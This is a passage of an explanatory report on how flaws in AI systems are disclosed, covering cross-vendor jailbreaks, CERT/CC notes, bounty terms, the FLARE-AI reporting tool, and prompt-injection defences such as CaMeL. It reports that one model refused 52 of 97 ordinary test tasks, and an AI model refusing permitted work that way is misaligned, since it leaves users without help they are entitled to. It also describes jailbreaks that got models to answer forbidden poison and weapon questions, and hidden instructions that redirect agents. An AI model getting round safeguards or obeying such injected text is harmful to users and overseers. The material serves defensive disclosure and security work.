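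A finder can limit both risks by telling the vendor before the government, or at the same time, and giving everyone the same publication date. An agency that knows the flaw will become public in 30 days has less to gain from delaying the fix. OpenAI's policy offers weaker protection than Project Zero's because it sets no date and allows the company to inform government bodies instead of the vendor. Gold Eagle's managers could reassure finders by promising to pass every valid report to the vendor within a few days, and publishing how many reports they hold and how long they have held them.

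## How flaws in AI systems are reported and disclosed

Every deadline discussed so far is based on the assumptions that one vendor can fix the flaw, that the fix eliminates it, that users receive the fix, and that the details do little harm afterwards. These assumptions held fairly well for React and curl, but they often fail for AI models. A reworded question that gets one company's chatbot to explain how to make a poison may also work on competitors' chatbots. Each developer may only be able to make it work less often, and people who have downloaded a model can keep the old version indefinitely.

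### One flaw, several developers

In early 2025 CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuszmar reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven affected by the second. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought a weakness common to so many services increased the risk.

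It notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. OpenAI had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies.

The CERT/CC note includes a reply only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. DeepSeek's entry is marked "Not Affected", although the note lists its service as affected. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six vendors, yet the note also mentions that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services. It doesn't make clear which chatbots had changed.

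Without a coordinator, Kuszmar and Liddle would have had to find the right contact at every company themselves. A contract can also stop a finder from telling other affected companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already resolved, and neither agreement clearly lets a finder warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

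Anthropic uses more open terms for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it chose more open terms because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. The programme shows that a developer can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without barring researchers from publishing them.

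### Repairs that only lower the odds

Curl's maintainers could show that their fix had removed the memory flaw, but a developer who retrains a model or adds a filter usually only makes attacks succeed less often. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how existing disclosure policies would apply to typical machine-learning flaws. It found that patches often fix these flaws only partly and can be expensive or make the system perform worse, so it advised people who disclose them to emphasise ways of limiting the damage.

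Suppose a chatbot receives a million chemistry questions, of which 100 are attempts to get help with a poison. A filter might catch 95 of the attempts but wrongly block 1 per cent of the other questions, or about 10,000 questions from students and chemists. A stricter filter might catch three more attempts but block thousands more legitimate questions. The developer has to decide how strict to make the filter, and a finder may disagree with the choice.

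Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a developer may be able to block one class quickly and still have many others to deal with. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

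A deadline is of little use unless the finder and developer agree on what counts as a fix. They could agree at the start, for example, that fewer than one in 100 attempts must succeed in a fair sample of the attack.

The person reporting a flaw and the system's developer may still disagree about whether the sample used as evidence is fair. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an independent panel to settle such disputes. Organisers tried one at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, where participants received a document setting out the model's intended use and submitted statistical evidence of flaws. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that the arrangement is feasible, though it was an easier case than most because everyone there had accepted the rules beforehand.

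### Checking a repair from outside

Kuszmar had also reported an earlier jailbreak, which affected only ChatGPT. CERT/CC told OpenAI about it on 16 December 2024 and disclosed it publicly 45 days later. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that CERT/CC staff reproduced the flaw several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the forbidden question, said it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway.

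The note says that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" and quotes a spokesperson on the company's general wish to make its models safer. It doesn't say what OpenAI changed or when, or how often the jailbreak still worked. Anyone could read curl's repaired code, but people outside OpenAI could only test the ChatGPT fix by trying the jailbreak again.

If the prompts that exposed a flaw stop working, that is only weak evidence that the developer has fixed it. A filter may block the exact wording that the finder reported but miss a slightly different version. The developer may also have replaced the whole model for other reasons, or restricted the finder's account without changing anything for other users. Outsiders usually can't go back to the old version of a hosted model once it has changed, so a finder who didn't save the answers, dates and settings may be unable to prove that the flaw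 existed.

A finder can better test whether a repair works by withholding some wordings of the attack from the developer. Suppose she has 200 wordings and 60 per cent of them work. She sends the developer 150, chosen at random, and keeps 50. After the repair, she tests both sets from an ordinary account. If 1 per cent of the reported wordings still work but 40 per cent of the withheld ones do, the developer has mostly blocked the examples and left the weakness in place. If none of the withheld wordings works, the repair looks much better, though the true success rate could still be almost 6 per cent.

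Developers could make this easier by publishing a date and version number for every change to a hosted model. They could also give CERT/CC or another trusted outside tester access to the old version for a few weeks to compare it with the new one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When the developer of a downloadable model publishes repaired weights, the patch gap may never close for many users. Some may never hear about the new weights, and those who want dangerous answers have a good reason to keep the old ones.

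A warning can still help, because companies that run the model for customers and platforms that host it can switch to the new weights or put a filter in front of the old ones. These measures protect people who use the model through a responsible company, but they do not stop a criminal with a private copy. A finder who waits 60 or 90 days gives the companies time to act, but the method will work just as well on the criminal's copy when the wait ends.

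### FLARE-AI and the places a report can go

A finder also has to find out who accepts reports. In the study that introduced their own reporting tool, FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and 9 people who worked for AI developers. The rest came from groups such as coordination centres, incident databases and bug bounty companies.

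| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Route to publication | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI's content form | No | No | No | 6–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| CISA | No | Yes | No | 18–20 |
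| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | No | 15 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| OECD framework (not yet a public form) | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymity, nine offer a route to publication and eight have some process for sharing reports. The last figure is weak evidence of actual sharing, because it counts processes regardless of how often anyone uses them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

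They identified five problems in the design of these reporting systems. Many researchers don't know that the channels exist or what happens to a report afterwards. The channels accept different kinds of flaw and sort them into incompatible categories, and many vendors exclude jailbreaks, as Piao and colleagues found. The forms range from seven fields in OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 in MITRE's, and still miss useful details. Only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so the finder has to fill in a separate form for each one. Few of the forms include guidance on what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

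FLARE-AI is an attempt to replace this form-filling with one report. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to. For example, a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone would be a vulnerability, and a dangerous painkiller dose that nobody has yet taken would be a hazard.

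The answers also determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30, including the model's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and any plan to publish. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients. If the report names a model, the list includes its developer and suitable coordinators and databases. The researcher chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

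People can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so there is no collection of unfixed flaws for somebody to steal, but there is also no central record of how many reports got an answer.

FLARE-AI's effect on reporting is still unknown. Security researchers tried early versions with flaws they had already found, and the team improved the form after they pointed out confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the tool leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them sooner. Most of the experts they consulted were in North America and Europe. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but a developer that receives a report can still ignore it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for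 a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

An easier form could also bring in more duplicates. Some of the security researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts might flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar reports despite different wording. Given what happened to curl, developers would be wise to have such software before FLARE-AI becomes popular.

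### What coordinators and regulators can do

Reports sent through FLARE-AI to CERT/CC enter VINCE, CERT/CC's usual disclosure platform. CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI incident team at the same university institute review the reports and contact affected companies where necessary. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

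The institute has worked on this problem for years. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received identifiers as software flaws do. The institute began planning the incident team in the summer of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

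CERT/CC's AI cases show that a coordinator can reach many companies at once, confirm a flaw independently and publish even if the companies say nothing, but it can't make them answer. The same problem arises with ordinary flaws in AI software. When CERT/CC coordinated a flaw in MS-Agent, a framework for building AI agents, the vendor supplied no patch or statement, according to *CERT Recently Published Vulnerability Notes*. CERT/CC could only advise people to run the software in trusted environments and limit what it could do.

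Regulators can demand answers, but the reporting laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It places no such duty on outside researchers, and FLARE-AI doesn't produce reports in the form that regulators require. California's law on advanced AI models requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as developers, but its definition of those incidents mostly covers events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophes. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone uses it would not normally qualify.

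### Transluce's refusal to give developers a veto

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote its rules specifically for flaws in AI. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable
- malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and would gain meaningful help from it
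- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible

Transluce generally tells the developer first about ordinary security flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, and publishes within 60 days. If it thinks a flaw affects other models, it may also warn their developers and the platforms that host them.

Most problems with a model's behaviour, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech, fall into a separate category called behavioural flaws. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages the delusions of distressed users, for example, keeping this secret for sixty days would mainly protect the developer's reputation. Attackers would gain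 little from learning about the flaw, and families could use the information to choose another product.

The separation is sensible, but a dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix would not meet the third condition for a security vulnerability, so Transluce's general commitment to warn the developer would not apply. For the worst cases, the policy has an exception that lets Transluce withhold information likely to do more harm than good, especially about downloadable models that nobody can patch. It would be simpler to classify a flaw by the harm it could do and use the chance of a fix to decide how long to wait.

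A developer can extend Transluce's 60-day wait before publication only if Transluce agrees and the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. According to the policy, this keeps Transluce free to publish its research and holds developers accountable. A developer that could veto publication could leave the flaw unrepaired and still keep customers from learning about it. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, the AI security company HiddenLayer also waits 60 days and may add 30 if, for example, the vendor is about to release a fix.

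Transluce may also skip the advance notice if a developer offers no safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against researchers. However, Transluce sometimes gets special access to a model in return for a binding non-disclosure agreement, and then promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement permits. This leaves a large gap in the rule, because a developer could use the agreement to regain its veto.

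### A weakness shared by four models

Suppose a researcher finds that rewording questions in a certain way gets past the safeguards of three hosted models, A, B and C, and one downloadable model, D. She rewords 50 questions about poisons that the models normally refuse to answer, and asks each model the same set. A answers 30, B 22, C 9 and D 41. She saves the answers, dates and version numbers before telling anyone.

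She should tell all four developers on the same day. If she enters A's bounty programme first, its non-disclosure agreement may stop her from warning the other three, so she needs to read the terms before she submits anything. She should also tell two companies that run D for large numbers of customers, and CERT/CC, which can keep trying to reach a developer that doesn't answer. FLARE-AI could send the report to many more places than these seven, but each would add to the risk of a leak, and she should leave out public databases until later.

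The researcher sets a single publication date, 60 days away. Developer A repairs its model on day 12 and developer B on day 35, while developer C doesn't reply. If she published as soon as A had finished, she would leave the other models exposed. Waiting does little harm to A's users, because a change to a hosted model, unlike React's public patch, doesn't reveal to attackers what was repaired. On day 50 she tests the models with wordings she hasn't shared with the developers. If B's repair turns out to be weak but B is working on a better one, she can give it two more weeks before she describes the method. She should not give C extra time just because it hasn't replied.

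No publication date solves the problem with D, because old copies will still answer after 60 days, even if its developer has released better weights and the two companies have added filters. The harm the method would do depends on what D knows and who would use it. A skilled attacker with D's weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and doesn't need her wording, but an unskilled one might copy and paste it. Publication adds little danger if D's answers are no better than a library book, but if they would really help someone make a chemical weapon, she should keep the wording private even after A, B and C have fixed their models.

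Publishing a method, when it is safe enough, lets others check a researcher's work and lets developers she didn't contact test their own models. It also keeps the developer of the flawed model from simply denying the result. But a jailbreak may be text that anyone can copy, and some copies will still work if a fix only lowers the success rate.

If a researcher publishes only her results, customers and lawmakers learn which safeguards failed and attackers learn much less. But readers then have to trust her, and a developer can accuse her of exaggerating. CERT/CC could reduce this problem by reproducing the flaw, as it did with ChatGPT, and confirming her figures. As a compromise, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let non-disclosure agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable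 time has passed.

The argument for publishing neither is that even a hint may help an attacker, as OpenAI has warned about software flaws. An attacker who learns that rewording works could ask another model to try thousands of versions. This is a good reason to leave the type of rewording out of an early announcement, but not to hide that D answered 41 of 50 forbidden questions. A company choosing a model for its customers needs to know that, and the number alone doesn't tell an attacker how to repeat the result.

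On day 60, she should publish all four results with the dates and versions she tested. She can describe the general method once A, B and C withstand the wordings she kept back, unless D's answers are dangerous enough to rule it out. She can share the exact wordings privately with developers and with researchers who need them to check her work.

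## What "secure by design" asks of AI developers

Disclosure programmes address flaws in products that companies have already shipped. Secure by design is the policy that makers should remove security risks while they build a product, rather than leave them for customers to deal with. CISA began its campaign for this policy in April 2023. In the wording that Lai and Spring quote, makers should build a product so that it "reasonably protects" against intruders gaining access to devices, data and connected systems. "Reasonably" matters because nobody can promise flawless software.

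Secure by default means that a product's initial settings should keep customers safe without their having to change anything or pay extra. Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from an industry guide that if 80 per cent of users don't need a feature, it should be off by default. An email assistant can be well designed but have a bad default if its maker builds a reliable way to require approval before it sends a message, then ships it with that requirement switched off.

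### Why makers should carry the burden

The argument for the policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A maker can usually remove a risk more cheaply than its customers can.
2. Buyers cannot judge a product's security, so they cannot reward makers who do it well.
3. Makers can prevent whole classes of flaw by changing how they build products.
4. Makers should therefore carry most of the burden.

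A maker can often fix a problem with less total work than its customers can, because it only has to fix it once. If 10,000 customers each need two hours to find and change an unsafe setting, the full fix takes 20,000 hours, and some customers never do it. The maker might need 200 hours to change the default.

In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly, then CISA's director, compared software to the cars of the early 1960s. People blamed drivers for fatal crashes until campaigners showed that bad design was also responsible, and manufacturers then added seat belts and airbags. She thinks people now blame software users in the same way for not installing updates. The comparison is limited because attackers study software defences and look for ways around them, while a seat belt keeps working for years.

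Buyers have trouble rewarding good security because two products that look alike in a demonstration may differ greatly in their code. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), CISA has published questions for buyers to ask, such as which classes of flaw a vendor has already eliminated. A bank can write the answers into a contract, but a dentist who buys a subscription with a credit card can't. AI agents are even harder to judge, because ignoring ten hidden instructions in a demonstration is weak evidence that an agent will ignore the eleventh.

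AI products also tend to have several makers. One company trains the model, another builds an email assistant on it, and a third, the customer, connects the assistant to its own files. The model's developer can train it to resist hidden instructions, which helps everybody who uses the model. But only the assistant's maker can decide whether it may send email without approval, and only the customer knows which files are secret. Each company should therefore be responsible for the risks it can reduce most easily, rather than one maker carrying the whole burden. For an agent's permissions, the responsible company is usually the one that built the product around the model.

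### CISA's principles and pledge

Under the three principles in CISA's guidance, software makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, embrace "radical transparency and accountability", and lead from the top, so that executives are responsible as well as engineers. Later in 2023, CISA and agencies from a dozen other countries expanded the guidance and extended it to makers of AI systems and models.

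In May 2024 CISA turned the principles into its *Secure by Design Pledge*, which has seven goals. Companies that sign promise a good-faith effort to work toward the goals over the following year, and those that make measurable progress should publish how they did it. The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, but not consumer products. It would therefore apply to a company's internal chatbot, but not to the version its employees use at home.

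The pledge doesn't mention AI models. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each goal could mean for them, not CISA's text.

| CISA's goal | A possible equivalent for AI products |
|---|---|
| Increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password | A person's confirmation, outside the conversation, before an agent pays, deletes or publishes anything |
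| Reduce default passwords shared across a product | No tool permissions until the user grants them, and separate credentials for each agent |
| Reduce whole classes of vulnerability | Designs in which the text an agent reads cannot add new actions, and model files that cannot run code |
| Help customers install security patches | Dated notices when a hosted model changes; for downloadable models, a stated support period and warnings about old weights |
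| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Permission to test the model's behaviour as well as its software, with protection against account suspension |
| Issue accurate and timely CVE records | Records that name the product, the model's version and the tools involved |
| Give customers evidence of intrusions | Logs of every tool call and of what the agent had read beforehand |

An agent with every permission switched on is fairly similar to a device with a default password. Any stranger who knows the password can get into the device, and any stranger who can get the agent to read their text may be able to misuse its permissions. But an agent can also ask for approval too often. Someone who sees forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so the agent should ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

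Secure-by-design advice on logging is harder to apply to AI agents. CISA suggests that cloud providers keep logs for a period such as six months at no extra charge. A list of tool calls would show that an agent emailed a stranger, but not why. An investigator would also need the text the agent had read, and storing that text creates a second copy of users' private mail. The developer could instead store a pointer to each document and a hash of its contents. The investigator could then check whether a document had changed, but could not recover a deleted one.

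### Why two of the goals need outsiders

A company that signs the pledge promises a disclosure policy that authorises public testing, rules out legal action against people who follow it in good faith, gives them a clear way to report flaws, and lets them publish in line with coordinated disclosure. The policy is useful only if outsiders use it. An AI developer could also keep this promise in full and still suspend researchers' accounts, which is the threat that matters most to many researchers.

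A published policy can also fail in practice, as happened at CISA. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, found keys to CISA's government cloud accounts in a public code repository. He sent nine emails that nobody answered, and CISA learned of the problem in May 2026 when a reporter called. CISA's disclosure platform was for flaws affecting the wider community, not flaws at CISA itself. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the agency admitted its channels "were not well defined".

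In July, CISA and four partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published advice on running a disclosure programme, which a CISA official linked to Secure by Design (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The agencies recommended a safe harbor, the widest possible scope for testing, and a reply within two or three business days. They also advised vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes. The non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks are hard to reconcile with that advice, although the agencies were writing about software, not instructions for making weapons.

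CVE records depend on outsiders because a vendor can easily leave out a flaw that nobody else knows about. Someone who reported a flaw can notice if its record is missing or lists the wrong versions. Under the pledge, companies should issue records for at least the critical and high-impact vulnerabilities that customers have to patch or that attackers are already exploiting, whoever found them.

That minimum was written for software that customers install, and it excludes many flaws in hosted AI products. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers and knew of no attack, so the pledge would not have required a CVE record for it, though Microsoft published one anyway. A better minimum for AI would include any serious flaw that could already have exposed a customer's data, because the customer may need to check its logs even if it has nothing to install. Both the pledge and the July advice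 include flaws that a vendor finds itself, but OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers largely leaves them out.

### Some classes of flaw can disappear

Software makers can design out some old and common classes of flaw. In a language such as C, programmers have to make sure that data fits into the space they set aside for it. When it doesn't, it can spill into neighbouring memory, as happened in curl. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks the limits automatically, so the same mistake usually causes an error message or a crash instead of giving an attacker an opening. A company that chooses such a language prevents flaws of this kind that nobody has discovered yet.

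Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 per cent in about five years, after it moved most new code to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. This is encouraging because, as Help Net Security points out, fully rewriting a large program can take years and cost a great deal. But memory safety doesn't make a program secure in other respects. React is written in JavaScript, a memory-safe language, and still had a flaw that let strangers run code on other people's servers.

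Programmers can similarly prevent SQL injection, the database attack that NVIDIA compared to prompt injection, by using parametrised queries. The website sends its command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent fix, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against building applications as if they did. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, he thinks developers may never fully solve the problem and should instead limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds. Filters and special training can make attacks succeed less often, but testers have defeated many of these defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

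### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, changes the program around the model without fixing the model's weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find the notes of Monday's meeting and email a summary to her colleague Priya. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so a hidden instruction in the notes can change its decision. CaMeL divides the work:

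1. A planning model sees the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets a summary and sends it to Priya.
2. Another model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call it checks the data against the company's rules, such as a ban on sending private files to people who aren't allowed to read them.

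If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the model that reads them may try to follow it, but it can't send anything because the program has no step that emails the stranger and nothing in the notes can add one.

The company's rules matter when the request depends on the notes. If the employee asks the assistant to email the file to whoever chaired the meeting, an attacker who can edit the notes can choose the recipient without adding a step to the task. A rule against sending the file outside the company would stop the attacker from choosing an outside recipient.

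CaMeL can't guarantee a truthful summary. Hidden text might cause the second model to write that the meeting has moved to Friday, and Priya would receive the false date even though the program ran as planned. A developer also has to think carefully about what counts as an action. In EchoLeak, the data escaped through the content of Copilot's answer, so the software would have needed to check what an answer could load as strictly as it checked an outgoing email.

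### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, workplace chat, banking and travel, and 35 harmful goals for an attacker to pursue through hidden instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, reports a test of adapted CaMeL code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, so the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.5 per cent. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and wanted their own system to do well, and their adaptations may have made CaMeL less useful than it could be.

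Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one in charge of the others, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and each arrangement. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
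| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all succeeded when one agent passed untrusted text to another. The second agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so the untrusted text reached the planning model, which should never receive it. The extended version sends instructions and data between agents separately, which closed this route. A company therefore can't show that a group of agents is safe by testing each one alone.

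GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the test's attacks may have been too weak, since determined testers have broken through every leading model they have tried. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the test's setting with attacks. AgentDojo may therefore be too easy, and too recognisable, to show how much protection a separation like CaMeL's adds to the newest models. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, also worked on this study, so it isn't a fully independent check.

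To measure the loss of usefulness, the same team used 112 multi-step professional tasks from another test, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to fix its plan before it saw any data. If the real figures were in an attachment mentioned in the meeting notes, an ordinary agent could open it, but CaMeL could do so only if the original program had allowed for attachments.

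Switching on the company's rules on data also halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed in AgentDojo, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). The paper reports gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL follows what a program does with a secret, but an observer can sometimes learn something from a step the program skipped. The paper's own system has a mathematical proof that rules out such leaks, and it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without the rules. Hidden instructions still succeeded in two of its 1,296 attacked runs.

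Agents that operate a whole computer are much harder to plan for, because nobody knows in advance what will appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL needed plans with about 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with five calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo. CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as one of its gaps. If the employee copies a paragraph from a malicious website into her request, the planning model will treat it as part of her request.

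So the premise holds for only part of the problem. Developers can stop untrusted text from adding actions to an agent's plan, which prevents many of the worst outcomes, but they can't yet stop it from misleading the model. Protecting the plan this way also reduces an agent's usefulness more than parametrised queries reduce a program's. A bank whose agent makes only a few kinds of payment can plan them in advance and should probably accept the loss. For a general web assistant, the loss may be too large, and its developer has more reason to restrict what the agent can access.

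### What voluntary promises have achieved

The number of companies that had signed CISA's pledge grew from 68 at its launch to 367 in June 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security company Bright Defense. Bright Defense recommends that buyers use the list to question their suppliers. The list is a weak guide to a product's security, because companies write their own progress reports and CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that they keep it.

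Nobody has published a good measurement of what the pledge changed. Help Net Security concluded that years of voluntary pledges had underdelivered. CISA's August 2026 review found that 41.5 per cent of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities involved types of weakness ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. That is a poor record for the industry, but it doesn't show that the pledge failed, because the catalogue covers products from companies that never signed and code much older than the pledge.

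A fairer test would compare companies that signed with similar ones that didn't, before and after 2024. It would have to count exploited flaws rather than CVE records, because a company that becomes more honest about its flaws will publish more records. CISA warns against treating a rise in CVE records as a bad sign.

The programme has also lost much of its support. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead it, resigned in April 2025 (Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*, 2025). CISA's acting director said the approach would "evolve", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency lost over a thousand staff and almost $500 million in funding. Nicholas Andersen, who now runs it, said it could still do its work (SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*), while Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described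 the agency as weakest when the country needed it most.

CISA still uses the Secure by Design name and issues advice. Its guide to open-source software for federal agencies, published in July 2026, covers how to evaluate open-source AI models (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). In an October strategy, it promised more guidance on software security and on what products contain (Executive Gov, *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*). Advice takes few resources to produce, but a smaller agency will find it harder to follow up with hundreds of companies.

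### Government codes and standards for AI

Governments have also written rules specifically for AI, most of them voluntary.

| Document | Legal force | What it adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, 2023 | Voluntary | Advice on design, development, deployment and operation |
| NIST's profile for AI development, 2024 | Voluntary | Security tasks for training data and model weights |
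| UK *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, 2025 | Voluntary | Thirteen principles, later the basis of a European technical standard |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Duties for makers of many AI products, though not written mainly for AI |

CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote the 2023 guidelines, which 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed. The guidelines apply to every type of AI system, not only the most powerful models. CISA aimed them mainly at companies that provide AI systems, including those that build on another company's model. This is sensible because those companies control the systems' permissions and tools.

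NIST, the US standards institute, has a framework for developing software securely. Its AI profile adds tasks that ordinary software doesn't need, such as checking training data for tampering before use. The profile covers how companies develop models more than how they run them, so a developer could follow it closely and still release an agent with dangerous default permissions. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two non-profit groups, added AI to their guide to the NIST framework. They recommend testing and reviewing model-written code in the same way as human-written code.

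The UK code assigns separate duties to developers, to the organisations that operate AI systems and to others in the chain. Developers and operators should both publish a disclosure policy, for example. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. A standard can have practical force even when no law requires it, because buyers can put it in contracts and assessors can check products against it, whereas the pledge has no such check. But it is easier to confirm that a disclosure policy exists than that an agent resists hidden instructions, and companies may concentrate on whatever is easiest to prove.

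### The EU's binding rules

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of "products with digital elements" sold in the EU. According to Mondaq's summary, they must assess security risks throughout a product's life, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones without delay. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

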